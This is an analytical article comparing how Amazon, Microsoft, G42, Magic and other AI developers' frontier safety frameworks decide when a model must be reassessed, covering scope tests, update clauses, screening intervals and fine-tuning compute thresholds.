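# When frontier AI safety frameworks require a new risk assessment: Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon compared with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

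## What the Seoul commitments ask for and what counts as a trigger

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. The most common risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a framework covers how and when a company will test a model for dangerous abilities, and how the results affect decisions to develop or release it.

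Deciding when to assess a model is difficult because the model and its use can change after testing. The company may train it further, connect it to new tools or open it to more users. A trigger is a condition that requires or permits a new risk assessment of a model. Without one, a company can follow its framework and still sell a model very different from the one it tested.

### Seoul, May 2024

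Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024 (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Days before that summit, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the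 total to twenty.

The commitments are voluntary, and not every signatory kept the central one, which was to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, listed twelve published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

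Paragraph I of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets the main rule on timing. The companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They commit to do this before deployment in every case, but before and during training only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examines disclosure at those two earlier stages, since the companies also promised transparency about how they carry out the commitments.

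All three moments come before release. Suppose a company assesses a model in April, releases it in May and gives it the ability to run code in October. The company could argue that it assessed the model before deploying it and owed nothing more. A critic could answer that the October version is a new system, which needs its own assessment before deployment. Both readings fit the text, because the commitments contain no rule for when a changed model becomes a different one.

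Other passages narrow the gap a little. A lifecycle presumably continues after release. Paragraph II also requires companies to monitor how close a model is to breaching a risk threshold, and paragraph V requires them to have processes to monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate. Monitoring implies checking more than once, but neither paragraph specifies an interval, a size of change or an event that would require another check, so a company that checked once a year and one that checked every week could both claim to comply.

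The definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore fall outside the definition because competitors have released better ones, even if its own capacity for harm stays the same or grows with each update.

This looseness is defensible because a fixed list of events drawn up in May 2024 might have become outdated. The signatories note in the text that the science is evolving, and they may change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly. However, the commitments leave almost all questions about updates to each company's own framework.

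### What can change after the test

The main training run usually uses most of the computation needed to build a model. Engineers measure its size as training compute, the number of operations used, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model a little further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work through many steps, and it involves no training. Because training methods keep improving, some developers count effective compute instead of raw compute, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.

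METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, warns that fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding can raise a model's abilities substantially. A test that leaves them out may therefore underestimate what the model can do. So may a test of a model that refuses harmful requests, if someone later finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. In a passage METR quotes, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

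A test result matters mainly in relation to a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Reassessing a model can therefore change a company's conclusion, and when a company must reassess depends on how it has written its triggers.

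### The parts of a trigger

This invented trigger is clearer than most real ones: "For any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, we will carry out a full assessment whenever a new version scores ten points higher on our biology test than the last version we assessed." It has five parts, and changing any of them gives a different rule.

The scope test decides whether a model falls under the framework, and here it is a compute threshold of 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers use such a threshold and let smaller models bypass assessment, unless a model has a speciality that calls for a closer look, such as training mainly on biological sequence data. A narrow scope test can prevent the rest of a framework from applying. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) expected its rules to apply only to future models not yet in development, so no event would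 have brought its existing models under them.

The next part of a trigger is the event, in this case a gain of ten points. The gain has to be measured against a baseline, which is an earlier model or version. Suppose the last assessed version scored 50 and the company then releases versions that score 56, 62 and 68. If the baseline is the last version assessed, the gain reaches twelve points at the second release and triggers a new assessment. If the company instead compares each version with the last one released, every gain is six points, and the model can gain eighteen points in total without a new assessment.

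xAI (2026) states in its framework of 30 June 2026 that it "will" run a full assessment at least once a year and "may" run smaller tests when it releases an updated model. Only "will" creates an obligation that outsiders can check, since a company could run the tests without saying that it "may".

Assessments also vary in depth. A screening assessment is a quick, mostly automated test that a company uses to decide whether it needs a full assessment. In the common form, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the company compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of models already tested, which takes days. A closer study tests whether the model supplies a particular skill that attackers need but now lack, such as a laboratory technique that a novice wouldn't know. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. In the most demanding method,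 a simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without it. The Forum says this requires so many resources that it may not be feasible for every model. A full assessment is the complete set of tests and risk judgments that a given framework describes, and it may include all of these methods.

A company that screens first saves a great deal of effort on models that have barely changed, but if the screening test misses a gain in capability, the full assessment never starts. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given rise in benchmark scores means for real-world abilities.

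### Five kinds of event

The frameworks differ mostly in which event triggers a new risk assessment. The examples use an imaginary company called Tarn, which sells a model called Tarn 4.

A release trigger requires an assessment before a company makes a model available to outside users. Tarn finishes Tarn 5 and assesses it before subscribers can use it. A release is easy to identify and plan around. But if Tarn's own engineers have used the model since the spring, the trigger did not cover those months, and risks from internal use, such as theft of the model or sabotage by it, may already have arisen.

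A capability trigger requires a new assessment when the model becomes more capable. Tarn's framework, for example, requires one after any rise of 15 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises. Tarn 4 solved 40 per cent of them and an updated version solves 60 per cent, so the update needs a new assessment. This type of trigger comes closest to tracking what matters, but someone has to test the model to learn that it needs testing. Companies that rely on it therefore also need some regular screening assessment.

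A compute trigger avoids this circularity because it counts the arithmetic operations used in training. Tarn promises to reassess once a model has used twice the training compute of the last model it assessed, and it can tell from its own records when that happens. But giving the old model a web browser and a long-term memory adds no training compute, so it does not trigger a new assessment.

A calendar trigger requires assessment after a set time, even if nothing else has happened. Tarn retests everything it sells on the first of March and the first of September. This schedule catches small improvements that add up but are each too small to set off a capability trigger. However, a sudden jump in capability in April would not be tested until September.

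The last kind of trigger is the company's own judgment. For example, Tarn's head of safety might read a customer's account of something Tarn 4 did, find it alarming and order a new assessment. This discretion is useful because no framework can list every cause for concern in advance. It is weak as the only trigger, because if she read the same account and did nothing, outsiders couldn't point to a broken commitment.

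Real frameworks combine these. Naver, for one, joins a calendar trigger to a capability trigger that can bring the next assessment forward.

### METR's count of twelve frameworks

METR's December 2025 comparison covers the twelve frameworks then published, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, and records which of nine common elements each contains. One element is the timing and frequency of evaluations, which METR defines as concrete timelines for when and how often a company must run its tests, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment.

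METR credited nine of the twelve companies for that element, all except Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. It credited all twelve for accountability and for a policy on updating the framework itself, but only seven for intending to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests.

METR's count of nine companies does not show that all nine have said when they will reassess an updated model. Its heading covers the first test of a new model, tests during training and tests after release, and a company can be counted for the first of these alone. In the passages METR quotes as evidence, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Microsoft and Amazon) provide for testing a model again after an earlier assessment, whether after an update, after a gain in capability or at a set interval. G42's passage refers to evaluation throughout the model lifecycle but does not specify any event after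 release. The passages from Meta and Magic do not mention updated models. Meta's is about moving from first tests to deeper ones during a model's development, and Magic's sets the score on a coding test at which the company must have dangerous-capability tests ready.

METR's answer to its broader question is sound. But even for the six companies that received credit on this element, the credit doesn't show which baseline they use, how binding their wording is or how thorough the resulting assessment must be. The results can also become outdated, as with xAI, which received no credit but has since promised a full assessment every year.

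Other frameworks have been updated too. METR's comparison used Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached Version 3.4 by July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the latest on a page updated on 2 December. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its Frontier AI Framework. xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework, last updated in August 2025 (xAI, 2025), with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, first in an edition dated 31 December (xAI, 2025) and then in the June 2026 edition.

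Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as an OpenAI document, which is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI was still applying that framework to Astra two weeks later. In the dates below, "by" marks the month in which the Frontier Model Forum or METR cited a version that had already been published.

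| Company | Framework and version | Date | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | by April 2025 | |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | same title, by April 2025 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Version 2 | 8 April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework, by April 2025 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | same title, 31 December 2025; Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025; draft, February 2025 |
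| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 3.3, 26 May 2026; 3.2, 29 April 2026; 3.1, 2 April 2026; 3.0, 24 February 2026; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.0, 15 October 2024; 1.0, 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | by December 2025 | first version, 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | by December 2025 | 2.0, by April 2025 |

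## Amazon: assessment before each new frontier model and each major update

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, for the Paris summit. In its main rules on timing, Amazon says it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before it deploys new frontier models. It also promises to retest models already in use before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". Google DeepMind uses similar wording.

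Amazon repeats later in the document that every frontier model it develops will go through evaluations before deployment, and it reviews the results as part of its launch process. Its commitment to test models during training is looser. Amazon doesn't say how often or at what points it will test, so one test halfway through a long run would arguably satisfy the commitment.

### The update clause, word by word

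"Major" can be read in two ways. An update may have to be both large and able to raise capabilities, in which case a short fine-tuning run would not need a re-evaluation, however much it taught the model. Or the rest of the clause may define "major", in which case the same run would need one if it might make a real difference to capabilities. The grammar allows both readings, but the second suits a safety document better because the risk comes from an update's effect, not the work that went into it. Neither reading covers a series of small updates. Amazon names no baseline, so it could compare each version with the one just before it and never find a major change.

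Because the clause uses the word "could", Amazon has to re-evaluate when a gain is possible, without waiting for a benchmark to show one. Somebody must judge that possibility in advance, but the framework doesn't specify who, or whether they must write down their reasons. If Amazon skips the re-evaluation and the updated model turns out to be much more capable, critics can point out that the update clearly could have enhanced it. Amazon would then have to argue that the gain was not meaningful or the update not major.

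The word "meaningfully" sets a minimum, but Amazon gives no number for it. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers a questionnaire for AI developers, restates the promise as covering major updates that could "materially enhance model capabilities". Amazon defined neither word, and the change may mean nothing. But the framework's capability thresholds also refer to "material uplift" beyond what public tools offer. If Amazon meant the same thing in both places, only gains in dangerous abilities would count, and a large improvement in translation would not.

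The phrase "underlying capabilities" causes the most doubt. It clearly covers further training aimed at better reasoning or coding, and clearly excludes a lower price or a redesigned menu. It is less clear whether it covers connecting a model to a web browser, a code runner and a long-term memory while leaving its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Amazon could argue that the underlying capabilities haven't changed. But its cyber threshold concerns a model that helps someone automate the exploitation of software flaws, and a model that can run code and see the result is much better placed to do that than one that only answers questions. The answer should depend on the earlier evaluation. The old result still holds if Amazon tested the model with equally good tools, but not if it tested a weaker version without them.

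The clause covers changes to safeguards even less well. If Amazon relaxed a content filter on a deployed model, the clause would not apply because the model's capabilities would be unchanged, even though the earlier evaluation had relied on the stricter filter. The discovery of a new jailbreak would not trigger the clause either, because it is not an update. Amazon lists incident response, including fixes for jailbreaks, among its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to assess the model again afterwards.

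### No scope test and no calendar trigger

Both rules apply to frontier models, but Amazon never defines the term. It gives no compute figure or benchmark score and refers only generally to risks that arise as models "scale in size and capability". Under the Seoul definition, a frontier model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, quoted Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, as saying that its models "haven't been at the frontier". On a strict reading, Amazon might therefore not have had to do any assessments.

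Amazon has not taken that position, since it assessed two of its Nova models under the framework and called both "frontier-scale". Still, Amazon decides which models to call frontier, and the evidence can be mixed. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", meaning anyone can download the weights. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Ergo scored 74.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. But on Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1.

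Amazon's framework doesn't set a schedule for reassessing models either. Amazon promises to review the framework itself at least once a year, but a model that never received a major update could stay on sale for years without another test, even as outsiders found better ways to use it.

### What a trigger sets in motion

Amazon begins each assessment with a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limits of what the model can do in three areas. The model reaches the weapons threshold if it could give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the cyberattack threshold if it could help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It reaches the third threshold if it could replace human researchers in developing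 frontier models that would themselves pose severe risks. The evaluation methods Amazon lists are automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers (red teaming) and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

A "safeguards evaluation" then tests whether the protections around the model are adequate. If a model has reached a threshold, the evaluating team reports this to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment. If these can't contain the risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has better safeguards.

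For a new frontier model, the framework requires both evaluations. For an update, Amazon promises only to "re-evaluate". An update presumably gets both evaluations too, since Amazon describes its evaluation process as including both, but the framework doesn't rule out a lighter version, such as rerunning only the automated benchmarks. Outsiders might not learn that an update got a lighter evaluation, because Amazon promises to publish information about evaluations when it launches a frontier model but doesn't mention updates.

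### The case for tying assessment to launches

A major advantage of Amazon's rule is its simplicity. Amazon already decides before each launch whether a product is ready, and the framework gives safety results to the people who make that decision. Nobody has to keep a running total of effective compute or run monthly benchmarks to find out whether an assessment is due. The timing is also sensible, because a company can most easily fix or hold back a version that customers don't yet have. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson expressed the same view in September 2026, calling on AI labs to release models only when they are safe and fully tested.

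The word "could" also strengthens Amazon's clause because it avoids the circularity of a capability trigger, which requires a developer to assess a model to learn whether it needs assessing. The clause applies as soon as Amazon's engineers have reason to expect an improvement, which they usually do, because most major updates are meant to improve the model. Read in good faith, the clause would catch most of the changes that matter, but it depends on that good faith and on Amazon treating a change as an update.

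### Nova Premier, July 2025

Amazon's first public report under the framework covered Nova Premier, then its most capable model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier correctly answered 48 per cent of questions about errors in laboratory procedures, compared with 34 per cent for Nova Pro. It also scored higher on tests of computer security knowledge, but it did no better at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

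Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, put 120 biology questions to Premier. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that Premier had an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the weapons threshold. METR reviewed the tests on automated AI research and found that Premier had not crossed the threshold for that capability. Amazon judged the model safe to release.

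METR thought better prompts or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change its conclusion, which supports Amazon's decision not to reassess models after minor updates. But METR was judging a model well short of the threshold for automated research. The same fine-tuning matters more when a model is close to a threshold, and Amazon's update clause is the same however close the model is. METR also advised retesting the model periodically as its weights evolve, which the framework doesn't require.

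METR noted that content filters were active during some of Amazon's trials and recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards off. In one security exercise, a filter stopped the model before it produced a working attack. Krishna and colleagues treat this as evidence of safety, which is fair for the product as sold, but it is a weak measure of the model's maximum capabilities. If Amazon underestimates those capabilities at this stage, the error carries over into every later decision about whether an update matters.

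### Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026

The next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), used a similar design with a much larger human study. It found that the new model came within five percentage points of Premier on all five text benchmarks in biology and chemistry. On a test of practical virology, the model scored 29 per cent, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent. Lite had roughly caught up with the earlier flagship, so it was good that Amazon assessed it, and a scope test that exempts models for being small would be risky.

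Nemesys ran an exercise with nearly 800 participants and placed the model below the overall weapons threshold. But it found that the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and increasing its monitoring for radiological content, although its framework requires new safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold.

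For the cyber tests, Amazon's staff connected the model to software that let it act on practice networks on its own, then tried it as an assistant to a human tester. They saw only a marginal improvement, which was in cloud security. Because the evaluation included tools, it would still apply if Amazon later added ordinary tools to the product. METR again found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, relying mainly on results from Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its public release. This information helps with a gap in the framework, whose firm rule applies only before deployment.

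### "Every release"

Krishna and colleagues write that the framework "requires that every release undergo rigorous, domain-specific risk assessments before deployment". The Premier report contains the same sentence, so it doesn't mark a change of policy between 2025 and 2026. The sentence is broader than the framework, which covers new frontier models and major updates that could raise capabilities. Taken literally, "every release" would include minor updates and small models that nobody considers frontier. The researchers probably meant every release of a frontier model. Either way, a research report doesn't amend the framework, so only the framework's text is a safe guide to what Amazon has promised.

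Amazon's treatment of Nova Act, a service for building agents that carry out tasks in software interfaces, shows the difference in practice. Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, so it is a further-trained model with tools around it, very close to the doubtful case under the update clause. Krishna and colleagues report no separate evaluation of the custom version and describe the results for Nova 2.0 Lite as "also indicative" of it. They may well be right, but results from a related model do not amount to an assessment of the release itself.

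Amazon described Nova 2 as a family of four models but seems to have published a framework report on only one. In the 2026 report, Amazon promised others as later Nova models became generally available. Outsiders can therefore use a model before its report is due. For example, Amazon gave customers early access to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni through a service called Nova Forge. Amazon may still have tested the models that have no report. Some reports may never be due, because Amazon has been cutting back the Nova line. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon was retiring most of the flagship Nova models, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on a single new frontier model.

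Nova Forge also lets customers train their own variants of Nova, starting from versions that Amazon saved at different stages of training. A customer could meaningfully improve the model's abilities in a specialist field. The framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", but it is unclear whether that includes a model that Amazon began training and a customer finished.

Amazon's February 2025 framework still appears to be in force. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) quoted its weapons threshold in July in a comparison of company frameworks. The first yearly review was due in February 2026, but no revised edition has been found. Amazon could have carried out the review and decided to change nothing. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis,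 but no separate Amazon framework for that law has been found either.

For Ergo, the assessment before release matters most. Amazon promotes the model partly as one that users can customize with their own data on their own hardware. Users can make changes that would count as major updates if Amazon made them, and Amazon will not re-evaluate the result. They can also run the model without Amazon's filters. The maximal capability evaluation of an open-weights model therefore has to cover in advance what users could turn the model into with the safeguards off, as METR recommended for Premier.

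## Microsoft, G42, Magic and Naver: screening tests and set intervals that lead to deeper assessment

Amazon retests a deployed model when an update is expected to make it meaningfully more capable. Microsoft depends less on such forecasts. It runs a set of benchmark tests on its most advanced models at fixed points, which it calls a "leading indicator assessment". It uses the results to decide which models get a "deeper capability assessment".

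The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes frameworks as typically using two types of threshold in sequence. Microsoft's version is the most detailed in this section. G42, Magic and Naver each wrote a shorter rule based on a number or a benchmark comparison.

### Which models Microsoft screens

Microsoft's February 2026 framework takes its main scope test from the law. Microsoft screens any model subject to frontier-model requirements under laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly identify these models by training compute. It also screens a model after substantial fine-tuning. Its general AI governance programme covers its other models, including the many it builds for speed and low cost.

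Microsoft says the framework governs its own frontier model development, so it presumably doesn't cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft resells unchanged. Microsoft gives every model it has to screen under the framework a baseline level of security against theft, even before it has the screening results.

### Six abilities and four checkpoints

The screening covers six general abilities: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, as precursors to dangerous ones, on the theory that a model that plans badly and writes poor software is unlikely to help much with a sophisticated cyberattack.

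Microsoft screens a model during pre-training (the main training run), when pre-training ends, after post-training, and before deployment. If a result at any of these points is worrying, Microsoft can pause and add safeguards. It doesn't specify how often it tests during pre-training, which can last months.

After that, Microsoft repeats the screening at least every six months to measure what fine-tuning and new tools have added. Suppose it screens a model in January, connects it to a tool that runs code in February and fine-tunes it in April. The next screening, due by July, should pick up the effect of both changes, even if nobody thought either one important enough to test at the time. But by then customers could have been using the more capable version for five months.

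### What sends a model on to deeper assessment

Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" must have a deeper assessment. The whole design turns on this phrase, and the current framework doesn't define it.

The February 2025 version of Microsoft's framework required either a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities or better-than-frontier performance in most of them, which means at least four. Because both tests compared the model with the best in the world, a Microsoft model that only equalled its rivals would not have qualified for deeper assessment, however dangerous those rivals were. This is a bigger problem now that OpenAI has placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity than it was in early 2025.

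Microsoft may still use the old bar, or it may have adopted a lower one since. Without a definition, an outsider who saw all six scores couldn't tell whether Microsoft had to take the next step.

The deeper assessment tests for the dangerous abilities directly. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, such as by fine-tuning it for the task, connecting it to the most useful tools or having several copies work together. They are supposed to match the resources of a realistic attacker. Microsoft also considers how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weights models.

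Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each risk. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium partly automates tasks, such as choosing targets, for an unskilled attacker. A model rated high gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help in carrying out highly disruptive attacks. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and stronger safeguards, then another evaluation to confirm that the safeguards have lowered its rating to medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't lower the rating that far.

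These ratings cover weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks in 2026 but is still researching how to evaluate them, so it has no published levels to use in a deeper assessment of either risk.

### Repeating the deeper assessment

Microsoft has a separate rule for repeating a deeper assessment. It says it will do so if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as when it allows the model to be fine-tuned or when significant fine-tuning might affect one of the tracked risks.

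Microsoft's "risk profile" is broader than the "underlying capabilities" in Amazon's clause. The rule applies when Microsoft lets customers fine-tune a model, even before anyone has changed the model, because customers now can. By the same reasoning, relaxing a content filter should count as a material change if the model was judged safe partly because of that filter. A newly discovered jailbreak is harder to classify. It makes the model riskier, but both of Microsoft's examples involve something a person does to the model or permits others to do.

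The material-change rule applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment. If a model scores too low in screening to need one and Microsoft later fine-tunes it on virology, Microsoft does not have to test it again until the next six-monthly screening, unless the fine-tuning was large enough to require an earlier screening.

The two rules also overlap. Taken literally, they would require a deeper assessment every time a six-monthly screening found that a model had frontier capabilities, even if the model hadn't changed, which would make the material-change rule almost pointless. Microsoft more likely means that a model gets its first deeper assessment based on screening and later ones only after material changes, but it should state this explicitly.

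### One third of the base model's compute

Microsoft screens a fine-tuned version of its own or another company's model if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the compute used to train the base model. For a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations.

Other developers often keep their compute figures secret, and Microsoft then uses a default threshold of one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This default is strict for very large models and lax for small ones. If the base model took 6 × 10^25 operations, one third would be 2 × 10^25, six times the default. If it took only 3 × 10^24, Microsoft could use more compute for fine-tuning than the developer used for the entire model before the default required a test. The lax case should be rare, because Microsoft intends the default for third-party frontier models.

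Microsoft doesn't say whether it adds successive fine-tuning runs together. If the base model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations from the earlier example is fine-tuned three times, with 2 × 10^24 operations each time, every run is half the threshold and none requires screening on its own. If the runs are added together, the third takes the total past the threshold, to 6 × 10^24 operations, or half of the base model's compute.

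It is also unclear what counts as the base model for a second run. If each fine-tuned version becomes the new base, the one-third threshold rises with each run. A team could then fine-tune a model three times, each time using 30 per cent of the running total, and reach about 2.2 times the original compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3) without any screening under this rule.

The most sensible reading would be to add up all the fine-tuning runs and compare them with the original base model, since a model generally keeps much of what it learned in earlier runs. How the runs are counted matters less for a model already in scope, because the six-monthly screening will measure their combined effect anyway. It matters more for a third-party model that can enter the framework only through the fine-tuning rule. If runs are counted separately and none is large enough, Microsoft never has to begin the six-monthly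 screening.

Even a clear rule on adding fine-tuning runs together would leave a weakness, because compute measures the size of a run, not its subject. A short run on dangerous material can matter more than a long one on customer service. The material-change rule handles this better because it has no minimum compute, but it applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment.

### What Microsoft changed between 2025 and 2026

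| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Models that Microsoft optimizes for frontier capabilities or expects to have them; any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models covered by frontier AI laws; models after substantial fine-tuning |
| Screening points | During pre-training, after it, and before deployment | The same, plus after post-training |
| Repeat screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
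| "Frontier capabilities" | Defined by comparison with the existing frontier | Not defined |
| Repeat of deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile |
| Discussion of how to improve the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The most important change is that Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment only after a material change. The 2025 version required a new one within six months even if nobody had altered the model, so testers could have tried tools and prompting methods that didn't exist during the previous round. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the new rule to unnamed "emerging industry standards". Anthropic has also dropped its own six-month rule.

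The change is defensible because deeper assessments are expensive and the company may learn little from repeating one on an identical model. The six-monthly screening also continues and could reveal that something has changed. But screening measures general abilities, so it is poorly suited to detecting that attackers have found a better way to use a model whose general abilities have stayed the same.

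The new scope test is wider in one respect and narrower in another. A model pre-trained with 3 × 10^25 operations fell below Microsoft's old compute trigger but is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Outsiders can also check a legal definition more easily than a company's expectations. But Microsoft has dropped its promise to screen any model that it expected might have frontier capabilities, however little compute the model had used. In 2025 Microsoft called the link between compute and performance imperfect, and said it would revisit its compute trigger as training became more efficient.

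*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that some commitments had weakened over time. Microsoft's revision, published two months later, added screening after post-training and the fine-tuning rule, but weakened the framework by dropping the six-monthly deeper assessment. The missing definition also weakens it, because it makes the remaining commitments harder to enforce.

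### G42: comparison with a model already cleared

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced its framework in February 2025. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, advised G42 on it. The framework starts with benchmarks that are easy to run and relate to a hazard such as biological weapons. In the passage METR quotes, G42 compares its model's scores with those of an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the capability threshold. If G42's model scores lower, G42 presumes its model is below the threshold too. If the early tests can't rule out a hazardous ability, G42 evaluates the model in depth.

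Suppose the cleared outside model scores 45 on a biology benchmark and G42's model scores 38. G42 can stop its assessment there. If fine-tuning later raises that score to 47, the presumption no longer holds and G42 needs other evidence.

G42's comparison is better than the one in Microsoft's 2025 definition. Microsoft asked whether a model was ahead of the world's best, and the answer can change whenever a competitor releases a model. G42 asks whether its model is weaker than one that experts have examined and found safe enough. This rule lets a small company rely on tests it could not afford to run itself.

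The presumption depends on the quality of the outside evaluation. If its testers used weak prompts or no tools, they may have cleared a model that was more dangerous than they realized, and G42 would repeat their mistake. Two models with similar benchmark scores can also have different strengths, for example if G42 trained its model on laboratory protocols that the benchmark barely covers. The passage doesn't require G42 to repeat the comparison after release.

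METR quoted the rule in December 2025, and G42 still offered the full framework on its website in February 2026. The website's summary of the framework leaves out the presumption.

### Magic: 50 per cent on a coding test

Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for writing software, uses a score on LiveCodeBench, a public test made from programming-contest problems, as its trigger. Under the policy as METR quotes it, if a model exceeds 50 per cent accuracy at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it to the public.

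So Magic must write the rules for an assessment once a model passes the 50 per cent mark, and those rules would determine which models have to take the tests. Magic also promises to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before public deployment if the model exceeds the current frontier of coding performance. A model that scored 60 per cent while competitors scored 80 would pass the 50 per cent mark without triggering this evaluation.

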